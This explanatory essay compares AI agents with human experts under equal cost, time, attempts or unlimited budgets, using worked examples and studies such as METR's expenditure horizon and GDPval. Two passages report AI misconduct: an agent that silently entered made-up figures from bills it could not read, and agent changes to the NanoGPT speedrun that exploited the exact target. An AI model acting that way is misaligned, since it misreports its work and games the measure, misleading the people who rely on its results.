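# Comparing AI with humans at equal cost, equal time, equal attempts or without limits: which comparison answers which question

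## What can be held equal when AI is compared with a human

Researchers often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it and human experts the same task, such as repairing a fault in a program or proving a theorem, and comparing the results. Most of the AI systems in such tests are now agents, which are large language models that work in many steps, running commands, reading the output and revising their work. Agents and people use resources at very different rates. An agent may finish an attempt in minutes where a person would take a day, but it may then need a dozen more attempts to get the answer right. The evaluator therefore has to decide which resource to hold equal, and that choice can change which one does better. One proposal is to base the choice on the question the evaluator wants to answer.

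### Money, elapsed time and attempts

The cost of human work is mostly wages, while the cost of AI work is mostly computation. A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and providers usually charge by the token. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, excluding the computation used to train it. Evaluators often measure test-time compute in tokens.

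Tokens may be the smaller part of an AI agent's cost. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, counts the cost of labour, tokens and the computers that run experiments. When it asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Token counts also depend on whether they include cached text. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) allowed each agent 100 million tokens per task, including earlier text that the model rereads from a cache at every step. Without the cached text, one agent's shortest session on a packing puzzle used about 3 million tokens.

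Elapsed time is the clock time from start to finish. Two agents or two people working in parallel on a job for an hour use one hour of elapsed time but cost twice as much as one.

An attempt is one complete try that ends in a submitted answer, and it has no standard price. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had several models repair faults in public software projects. One attempt cost $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than a cent with a cheaper DeepSeek model. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults, while a single attempt with Claude solved 26.7% and cost more than four times as much as the five combined. Both models are long out of date, but the same number of attempts can still cost very different amounts.

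Extra attempts help only if there is a checker, which is a person, test or program that can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the best one. Each software project in Brown and colleagues' study came with its own tests, so they could count a fault as repaired if any of the five attempts worked.

### Performance curves

A performance curve plots the score, or the share of tasks solved, against the budget allowed. Most published results give a single point on it. In a July note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) describes the usual practice as picking one level of expenditure and reporting each agent's score at that level. A single score is enough for most purposes if the curve flattens early, but it is less useful if scores keep rising at high expenditure. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a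 score as a lower bound on what the model can do if the curve is still rising when the test stops.

A curve of score against token budget can be drawn in more than one way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let each run continue to a large budget and recorded when it first reached its best score. For pass-or-fail tasks, the height of the curve at any budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. This curve can never fall, because an agent that finds the right answer and later abandons it keeps the credit. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) instead started the agents afresh at each budget and made them work until they had used it up. Some of those curves fall, because agents got problems wrong on a long budget that they had got right on a short one. The first method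 suits a setting where a checker catches the right answer when it appears, while the second is closer to a setting without a checker.

A plateau is the part of a performance curve where a larger budget brings almost no gain. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold at a gain of less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling of the budget. Li and colleagues place the plateau at the largest budget that still brings a statistically significant gain. This rule depends on the size of the test, because a small sample may fail to detect a real gain.

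The crossing point is the budget at which the human and AI curves meet and the leader changes. METR reports that agents currently tend to do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, which gives a crossing point in dollars. Liu and colleagues found one in time by running two agents for several days on a programming contest that has no perfect answer, only better scores. The agents improved quickly and then flattened, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook them. This is a single contest, and the people were picked from the top of its rankings, so it is weak evidence of when, if ever, an ordinary professional would catch up. The curves may never meet if returns to spending on agents no longer diminish faster than returns to spending on people.

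### The four comparisons

In an equal-cost comparison, the AI system and the human may spend the same amount of money on the task. In an equal-time comparison, they have the same elapsed time, whatever each spends. In an equal-attempts comparison, they may submit the same number of answers. In an unconstrained comparison, the AI system gets more test-time compute until its result stops improving or the evaluator can't afford more.

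Comparisons at equal cost, equal time or equal attempts each fix one resource and let the others vary. The unconstrained comparison removes the limit only for the AI, and usually keeps the human result measured under whatever limits the human had.

### An invented job

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A human expert takes 8 hours per job, costs $800 per job and succeeds on 70% of jobs. An AI attempt takes 20 minutes and costs $200. The AI fails on a quarter of the jobs however many times it tries, and on each of the others it has a 26.7% chance of success per attempt. It makes its attempts one after another, and a free checker ends the job when an attempt succeeds.

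With one attempt each, the AI succeeds on 0.75 × 0.267 of the jobs, or 20%.

For more attempts, it is easiest to work out the chance that all of them fail. On a job that the AI can solve, one attempt fails with probability 0.733, so k attempts all fail with probability 0.733^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general formula for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. Across all the jobs, the AI's success rate after up to k attempts is therefore

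S(k) = 0.75 × (1 − 0.733^k).

At equal cost, $800 buys four attempts. The chance that all four fail on a solvable job is 0.733^4, or about 0.289, so the AI's success rate across all jobs is 0.75 × 0.711, or about 53%. At equal time, the AI can make 24 attempts in 8 hours, at a cost of up to $4,800. The chance that all 24 fail on a solvable job is about 0.0006, so the success rate rounds to 75%. With no limit, that chance approaches zero and the success rate approaches 75%, because the AI never solves the other quarter of jobs.

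| Comparison | AI attempts allowed | AI budget | AI success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attempts | 1 | $200 | 20% | 70% |
| Equal cost | 4 | $800 | 53% | 70% |
| Equal time | 24 | $4,800 | 75% | 70% |
| Unconstrained | no limit | no limit | 75% | 70% |

The same AI loses two comparisons and wins two. It first beats a fixed human result of 70% on its ninth attempt, after three hours and $1,800. Its curve flattens later than the rounded figures suggest, since the rule that McFadyen and colleagues use counts it as flat only once the budget reaches 36 attempts.

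These budgets are upper limits, and the AI often spends less because the checker stops it at the first success. It spends an average of $600 per job in the equal-cost comparison and about $1,760 in the equal-time comparison, where about two-thirds of the money goes to jobs it never solves. An evaluator could instead match average spending. The AI could then make up to six attempts per job, at an average cost of about $775, and would succeed on 63% of jobs, still fewer than the human.

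### What the example assumes

The formula treats attempts as independent, so a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Real agents can also use a budget for one long attempt and learn from their mistakes during it. Liu and colleagues compared such long attempts with independent restarts and found that the long attempts often gained faster than restarts at first but more slowly later. A real curve could therefore rise more steeply than the invented one but flatten sooner.

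The division into hopeless jobs and equally hard ones is also a simplification, and it affects the result. If the AI had a 20% chance on every job, its single-attempt score would be the same, but 24 attempts would take it to 99.5%. A single-attempt score therefore doesn't determine how high the score can go with more attempts. In the mathematics data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, chances of success were spread out, with many problems close to zero. With that kind of spread, the average keeps rising slowly over many attempts instead of levelling off at 75%. Some problems do seem hopeless, however. Brown and colleagues gave one family of small models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none.

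The free checker is probably the most generous assumption. Brown and colleagues also tested a model on mathematics problems without a checker. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share answered correctly when a vote or a scoring model chose the final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Li and colleagues found the same problem in newer agents. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with a correct attempt by roughly half, but no method of choosing among the attempts achieved the full gain. How much a checker adds depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to a set of expert-knowledge questions, which added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, the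 feedback made no significant difference.

A checker that makes mistakes can be worse than an expensive one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy has a limit that more attempts cannot raise. If the checker in the invented job accepts 5% of wrong answers, each attempt at a solvable job has a 26.7% chance of ending the search with a right answer and a 3.7% chance of ending it with a wrong one, so about 88% of the answers accepted on solvable jobs are right. The AI's ceiling then falls from 75% to 66%, and the AI loses all four comparisons.

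The last assumption is that the human gets no extra budget when the AI does. In the unconstrained comparison, the expert still has 8 hours and $800. Even at equal time, the AI may spend $4,800, six times as much as the human, and the example doesn't show what six experts, or one expert with six working days, would have achieved for that amount.

An evaluator must also fix and report the human's skill, because it can change the result as much as the choice of what to hold equal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, evaluators should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how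 they were recruited and what resources they had. The evaluator must also fix and report the human's wage and the number of AI copies running at once. At $225 an hour instead of $100, the invented expert would cost $1,800, which would buy nine AI attempts, enough for the AI to win narrowly at equal cost. Running those nine attempts at once would pass the human's 70% in 20 minutes instead of three hours, but the evaluator would then pay for all nine on every job.

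## Why the question should decide what is held equal

The invented AI and the invented expert each win two of the four comparisons, and the results alone don't show which comparison to rely on. The case for letting the question decide has four steps:

1. Human and AI performance curves have different shapes.
2. Where the curves cross, the winner depends on the budget.
3. A question about the world implies that some resource is scarce for whoever has to act on the answer.
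4. The evaluator should therefore hold that resource equal, leave the others free, and report how much of them each side used.

The claim about shapes is an empirical one, and it may not stay true as agents improve.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty of METR (2026), gives a reason to expect different shapes. It compares improving an algorithm to picking apples, where each apple is an undiscovered improvement. A human can reach every apple but picks few per dollar, while an agent picks cheaply but can't reach above a certain height.

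Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Writing exp(z) for e to the power z, the share of apples left on the tree is

λ × exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × exp(−r_H·x_H).

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only spending on the human reduces.

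Cunningham and Shetty don't fit the model to data, so the following numbers are again invented. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples, and the rates per $1,000 are 0.1 for the human and 2 for the agent.

| Spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 26% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 29% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |

The curves cross at about $3,560, so an evaluator who tests both sides at $2,000 will correctly report that the agent wins, while one who tests them at $5,000 will correctly report that the human wins.

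The model also answers a puzzle that METR raises about such results. If an agent does better than a human for $1,000, why not run it twice and get twice the gain? In the example, the first run picks 26% of the apples and the second adds only 3.5 percentage points, because it searches the same low branches. Spending the second $1,000 on the human would add 7 points. Cunningham and Shetty derive the amount after which the next dollar should go to the human:

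(1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)].

Here, that is about $1,050. The agent therefore stops being the best use of extra money long before a human with the same total budget would outperform it.

The result also depends on who has already worked on the problem. Earlier human work removes low and high apples in the same proportion, so the crossing point stays at $3,560. If another agent has already spent $1,000, few low apples remain and the crossing point falls to about $100. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human even though two agents are not as good as two humans.

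The post's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, Muon, a new training method devised by people, cut the time by 21%. Two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, using standard tricks such as replacing slow loops with library calls. Muon came early in the contest, when there was more time to save, so the reductions aren't strictly comparable. The post also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd of a collection of open problems and that about six hundred remained. Its estimate of how far agents could push a well-studied problem as of March 2026 is loosely calibrated, at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another.

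The model's more important weakness for the argument is that it defines a low apple as one the agent can pick, so we can't use it to tell in advance whether a given problem has any high apples. It also leaves out people who work with AI help and assumes that neither side learns where to look.

There is also some evidence against a fixed ceiling on agents' scores. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly the shape they predict in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. But in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, RE-Bench co-author Joel Becker (joelbkr) recalls that the team expected the agents' curves to flatten quickly, and that they kept rising as more data came in. His account is weaker evidence against the claim that the agent and human curves differ in shape, since a curve that never flattens can still rise more slowly than the human one.

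### Swapping money for time

The winner can also change when time is held equal instead of money, because an hour of work doesn't cost the same for everyone. In the invented job, the AI can spend six times as much money as the expert in the same time.

AI systems differ from each other in the same way. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They ran 56 combinations of model, reasoning effort and supporting software on 50 tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld, using identical virtual machines, and recorded the score, time and cost of each. Some of the results were:

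| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 89.6% | 90 s | $0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 89.6% | 141 s | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 136 s | $0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |

Astra and Sonnet tie on score, but Astra is faster and Sonnet is cheaper. Opus and the medium setting of Gemini also tie, but Opus takes about half the time and costs three times as much. Aggarwal and colleagues also drew a frontier for each resource, showing the agents that no other agent beats on both score and that resource. At the high-scoring end, Opus and Astra are on the time frontier, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort is on the cost frontier. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort is both the fastest and the cheapest, at 74 seconds and about a cent per task,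 but it scores only 61.8%.

In the two Gemini rows, medium effort got the same score as low effort but took 250 seconds instead of 127 and cost twice as much. Low effort is therefore the better choice on these tasks whether time or money is scarce, but the scores alone don't show this. On OSWorld2, a harder set of tasks, the same increase in effort raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

### From the question to the scarce resource

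An AI laboratory deciding whether to spend its next dollar on researchers or on agents pays for both out of one budget, which is why METR prefers to measure performance against money. An equal-cost comparison matches the laboratory's choice. An equal-time comparison doesn't, because it lets the agent spend money that the laboratory could have used to hire people. A team that has to repair a server before morning is limited by time instead, and someone who can submit only one answer is limited by attempts, so the comparisons they use should hold those equal.

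McFadyen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to misuse. Results at large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets show what people with little money could do. They recommend that evaluators justify their choices by the goals of the test, the setting in which people will use the model, or the kind of actor they have in mind.

One reason to leave the other resources free is that a model's performance may level off because of a timeout or a cap on the number of steps, and the evaluator may then mistake the cap for the model's limit. Reporting how much of each resource the AI and the humans used lets readers who are limited by a different resource reuse the result.

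Some questions, such as "Is this model as capable as an expert?", don't imply a scarce resource because they aren't tied to a decision. The evaluator has to turn such a question into one that somebody would act on, and METR's survey of capability measures gives little guidance on which measure suits which situation. In other cases, the scarce resource is something METR mentions besides money, time or attempts, such as computing power for experiments or the number of times a solver may query the scoring function. A laboratory with plenty of money but no spare chips would learn little from an equal-cost result that assumed it could buy more chips. An equal-cost result also needs a date, because prices change. AISI points out that falling token prices let more users afford large token budgets.

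A buyer may also care about reaching a fixed standard rather than spending a fixed amount. It then makes more sense to hold the score equal and compare the money or time each side needs to reach it, which is one of the measures METR lists. In the apple example, picking 20% of the apples costs about $550 with the agent and $2,230 with the human, a ratio of four. At 29% the ratio is two, and at 35% there is no ratio because the agent never picks that many. This is an exception to the rule of holding the scarce resource equal, though the buyer still has to say whether they want to save money or time.

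### Hard cases

If an AI scores higher than humans at every budget, the choice of budget can't change the winner. This may be close to true for computer use. The published human result on OSWorld is 72% in 112 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 91% in an average of 90 seconds, at 53 cents a task. A person would have to earn less than about $17 an hour to do the task more cheaply. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from the original 369 tasks, not the 50 in the newer test.

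Even then, a lead on one resource may not hold on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort costs much less than Astra but takes 127 seconds, which is longer than the human figure. How to measure the size of the lead also still depends on the question. There is no crossing point to report, but METR notes that the ratio of costs at a fixed score is still informative.

A comparison should hold every scarce resource equal, so a buyer with both a fixed budget and a deadline needs one that limits both cost and time. On OSWorld2, with a limit of $3 per task on average and no deadline, the best agent that Aggarwal and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort, which scored 59.9%. With a limit of 25 minutes per task on average and no limit on cost, the best was GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort, which scored 76.9%. Neither agent meets both limits, and the best score among those that do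 is 35.3%. An equal-cost or equal-time comparison alone would not have shown this drop.

Sometimes the buyer can avoid this by putting a price on time. Suppose the only agents on offer for the OSWorld tasks were Astra at medium effort and Sonnet at high effort. Astra costs 29 cents more per task and saves 51 seconds, so the extra is worth paying if the buyer values the time saved at more than about $21 an hour. This doesn't work for a strict deadline, because a late answer may be worth nothing.

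The argument's main weakness is that an evaluator who has seen the results can still choose a question that favors their preferred winner. Stating the question, the resource and the amount before the test would remove most of that freedom. The amount matters because, in the apple example, an equal-cost comparison gives different winners at $2,000 and $5,000. Evaluators can also pick a budget for reasons unrelated to any decision. METR notes that some set a low budget because a higher one would bring most models close to the maximum score and make them hard to tell apart. A low budget is reasonable for ranking models but not for finding out what they can do.

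### Publishing the whole curve

Another view is that evaluators shouldn't choose a budget at all. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and trends that matter for safety. He proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute. AISI also recommends reporting curves, especially where performance may still be rising.

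When a study reports performance across a range of budgets instead of a single matched score, readers can find the result for their own budget, and a developer can't hide a weak result by choosing a favorable budget.

The usual reply is that a curve must still be plotted against some resource and read at some point. The claim about the resource seems right to me, but only when the chart also includes people, which is the case that matters here.

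A model's results can be plotted against the number of tokens it uses, but people don't use tokens. METR notes that comparing models with humans requires a common unit, such as dollars. Choosing that unit means choosing what to hold equal.

The choice of axis also affects how people read the same data. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for plotting AI cost as a fraction of human cost. If a new model can do jobs ten times as long as before, at ten times the cost, the gain appears on a dollar axis to come from heavier spending. But a person would also cost ten times as much for those jobs, so spending as a fraction of human cost hasn't changed, and the model is just doing bigger jobs. The scale of the axis matters too. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* says that many people were excited by OpenAI's early charts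 of test-time compute because they misread them. Each equal step to the right on the charts' logarithmic axis multiplies the compute, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

The claim that someone must read the curve at one point is weaker. A reader can instead use its slope, or the budget at which it crosses the human curve, the idea behind METR's expenditure horizon. An evaluator who records money, time and attempts for every run can also draw a separate curve for each and let the reader choose among them, much as Aggarwal and colleagues did with time and cost. The four-step argument then applies to the reader's choice instead of the evaluator's.

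The evaluator must still make part of the choice, for two practical reasons. People and agents may work differently if they expect a week rather than a day, so a one-day result taken from a week-long run may be misleading. METR therefore advises telling both their budget in advance. Human curves are also rare. According to METR, most benchmarks of AI research ability have no human baseline, or only a human score at 8 or 40 hours. An evaluator with one such score can draw the AI's whole curve but can compare it with people only at the budget those people had.

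## Equal cost: questions of economic substitution

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system for a job pays for either out of the same budget. If the AI does the same work for less money, the employer has a reason to replace the person with it, which economists call substitution. Time and attempts matter to this decision only so far as they cost money. The invented AI won at equal time only because it could spend six times as much as the expert, and few employers would pay that for five more successes in every hundred jobs. An equal-attempts comparison can make the AI look worse than it is, because it rules out a second attempt that may cost only a few cents.

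### What the cost must include

The price of an AI attempt is the easiest cost to find and often the smallest. An employer also pays for attempts that fail, for a person to review the results, for the computers an agent uses to run experiments, and for someone to repair or redo bad work. A fair comparison also includes the costs of human work beyond wages, such as supervision and hiring.

Suppose the AI may try up to n times, a person reviews every attempt, and a person does the job if no attempt passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes. The first try always takes place, the second takes place with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)^2, and so on. The expected number of tries is therefore

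(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p,

and the expected cost of a finished job is

expected tries × (attempt + review) + (1 − p)^n × human cost.

The price of the attempt should include the cost of any experiments. If a person can repair a bad draft for less than starting again would cost, the repair cost replaces the human cost in the last term. Because the job always gets done, this calculation holds the result equal and compares the cost of each route.

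With a $5 attempt, a $30 review, a human cost of $400 and p = 0.5, the costs are:

| Tries allowed | Expected tries | Attempts and review | Human fallback | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $35.00 | $200.00 | $235.00 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 1.5 | $52.50 | $100.00 | $152.50 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 1.75 | $61.25 | $50.00 | $111.25 | 3.6 times |
| No limit | 2 | $70.00 | $0.00 | $70.00 | 5.7 times |

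The employer saves far less than the factor of 80 implied by the prices alone ($400 and $5), because each AI attempt also takes $30 of somebody's time to review. With no limit on attempts, making the AI free would raise the saving from a factor of 5.7 to 6.7, while halving the cost of review would raise it to 10.

Another attempt is worth making if the attempt and its review cost less than the expected saving, p × human cost. Here, p must be above 8.75%. Below that, each extra attempt raises the expected total cost, even if the AI is cheap.

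### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, applied the same formula to professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and the cost analysis uses 220 of them. Experts in each occupation chose the better of two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a professional. The professional's work took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Assessing a model's deliverable took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

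Patwardhan and colleagues then worked out three scenarios. In the first, they divide the human cost by the model's cost and ignore quality. In the second, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task if the result isn't good enough. In the third, the expert keeps trying the model. A ratio below 1 means using the model costs more than not using it.

| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Bare cost ratio | One try | Repeated tries |
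|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The speed ratios follow the same pattern. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert on the raw figures, 1.12 times faster with one try and 1.39 times faster with repeated tries.

The paper calls the bare ratio "naive", and it would be a poor guide to buying. It ranks GPT-4o first by a wide margin, although GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that would lose the employer money. Review costs 24% of what the expert's work costs, so under the break-even rule a model has to win more than about 24% of the time to be worth trying, and GPT-4o wins half that often.

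GPT-5's own cost works out at about 76 cents per task, so a free GPT-5 would have saved almost the same amount. Even a model that always won would cut costs only about 4.2-fold if each deliverable still needed $86 of review. The win rates are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones, but the 4.2-fold limit applies to any model whose work needs as much checking.

Several of the paper's assumptions make the AI look worse than it may be. The formula counts a deliverable as a failure unless graders preferred it to an expert's, which is a higher standard than many employers set. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that sample is representative, at most 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. An employer who accepted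 the rest would cut costs by a factor of about 2.4 with a single try, compared with 1.18 under the paper's standard. The analysis also includes no cost for reviewing human work. If that review cost $86, the same as reviewing the AI's work, the 1.18 would rise to 1.24. Patwardhan and colleagues add that users would probably get better at prompting and reviewing after a failed try, which the formula does not include.

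Other assumptions favor the AI. The figures for repeated tries apply the average win rate to every task, but some tasks are harder than others. If GPT-5 had a 39% chance of winning on every task, allowing a second try would raise the saving from 1.18 to 1.32 times. If it instead won 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, which gives the same average, a second try would cut the saving to 1.10 times, because the expert would also pay to review second tries at tasks GPT-5 never wins.

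The tasks also came with full written instructions. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an ordinary workplace, someone has to write the longer version, and the formula doesn't include the time that takes.

Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Raters classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or at most 1.8% of all deliverables. At that rate, the $86 review pays for itself if it prevents mistakes that cost more than about $4,700 on average.

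### How failed tasks enter a saving

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, report much larger savings. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four AI agents. According to their summary, the agents delivered results 88.3% faster and cost 90.4–96.2% less, but did worse work, with success rates 32.5–49.5% below the humans'.

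The time and cost figures account for this failure rate differently. The 88.3% covers only tasks that both the humans and the agents completed. This avoids counting an agent as fast because it gave up early, but it also leaves out the time needed to redo the failed tasks. On all tasks, including failures, the figure is 88.6%.

Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures cover all the tasks, so a task the agent failed is counted as if the agent had finished it cheaply.

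Including the cost of failed attempts doesn't change the result much if the employer can recognize failures for free. If the gap in success rates is relative to the human rate, the worst agent would succeed about half as often as a person. The more expensive version of OpenHands would then cost about $4.73 per success, still 81% less than a freelancer's $24.79.

Recognizing the failures is harder. In one task, an agent that couldn't read scanned bills entered made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. To notice, a reviewer would have to compare the spreadsheet with the bills, which is much of the original job. If review cost the same share of the human price as in GDPval, and half of the attempts were good, trying the more expensive agent once and having a human do the task when it failed would cost about $20.70. The saving would fall from 90% to about a sixth.

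Wang and colleagues also found some direct evidence that checking takes time. Freelancers who chose to hand whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI, partly because they had to verify and debug the results, while those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster. The workers weren't assigned to these groups at random, and those who handed over whole tasks may have had less expertise. Still, the difference suggests that an employer should also price a combination of human and AI work, which a comparison of each alone leaves out. In one example, a person found and collected the data files that an agent had failed to handle, and the agent then finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

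### METR's expenditure horizon

For work that is scored rather than marked pass or fail, an evaluator can compare how much improvement an AI agent and a human each achieve for the money spent. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and the human achieve the same improvement, and estimated it on the NanoGPT speedrun.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken roughly 140 hours in total. Together these cut training time by 9.8%, or 1% for about every 14 hours of work. METR also had a language model use the code and discussion to estimate the hours behind every contribution, and scaled these estimates up because they were lower than what the contributors reported. Combining the two methods gave around 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400,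 which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents to try to beat the contest's record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and a cluster of 32 graphics processors. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that only look faster. To check for this, METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

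The last step was to find where each agent's curve met the human line, which was at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Below those budgets, the agent produced a larger gain than humans for the same money. At $10,000, the human line implies a gain of 4%, well above either agent's.

These results depend heavily on the price of human progress. METR recalculated them for two other prices. Each gain in the table below is a horizon divided by the price of a 1% improvement.

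| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the human price changes the Opus horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus. METR argues that the gain at the crossing point should be steadier than the horizon. That is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents' curves are nearly flat, but between $1,000 and $2,500 the gain for Opus rises elevenfold. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run, so it seems to be based on the assumption that the curve stays flat beyond the data.

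The higher of the two prices is easier to believe. The estimate leaves out the work behind published research that contributors borrowed from, as well as their background thinking and discussion. One contributor reported about 500 hours of the latter over the year, spread across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the roughly 24 hours that the two contributors spent on each of the six improvements. METR counted computing costs for the agents but only labour costs for the humans. This makes little difference, because the two contributors had spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing for 25 records between them, or at most about $320 per record.

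The quality of the agents' work counts in the other direction. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. He estimated that about 70% of the ideas were usable, but these accounted for only 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speed-up from GPT-5.5. He called GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loader the "coolest one". He rejected changes that exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before reaching it. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models.

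The headline horizons include the rejected changes. If the usable share is the same at every point on each curve, excluding them lowers the horizons to at most about $2,000 for Opus and $1,150 for GPT-5.5. METR also notes that earlier agents had already contributed to the March record, which probably left less for new agents to find.

### Why the verdict needs a date

In the invented job, $800 bought four attempts at $200 each, and the AI succeeded on 53% of jobs. If the price falls to $50, the same money buys 16 attempts and the AI succeeds on 74%, ahead of the expert's 70%, although its ability hasn't changed. The AI overtakes the expert once $800 buys nine attempts, at about $89 each.

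Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy but language models long did badly on. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to reach a winning score. It ran in two modes, the more expensive using about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* said that o3 wasn't yet economical. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, while even o3's cheaper mode cost $27.

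OpenAI did not disclose the cost of o3's expensive mode. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* reports that the cheaper mode scored 82.8% and cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, while the expensive mode scored 91.5%. Multiplying the cheaper mode's cost by 172 gives about $2,900 per puzzle, close to ARC Prize's first estimate of $3,000. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that ARC Prize raised its estimate to about $30,000 per puzzle the following spring. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives a new estimate of about $200 per puzzle for the cheaper mode, based on the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro.

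These estimates were for the same amount of computing but assumed different prices for a model that OpenAI hadn't put on sale. The Decoder reported that the version of o3 OpenAI later released scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, well below the December system. An employer could never have bought the December result, so its price remained an estimate. The person was cheaper on every estimate, by a factor of about 3 to 6,000.

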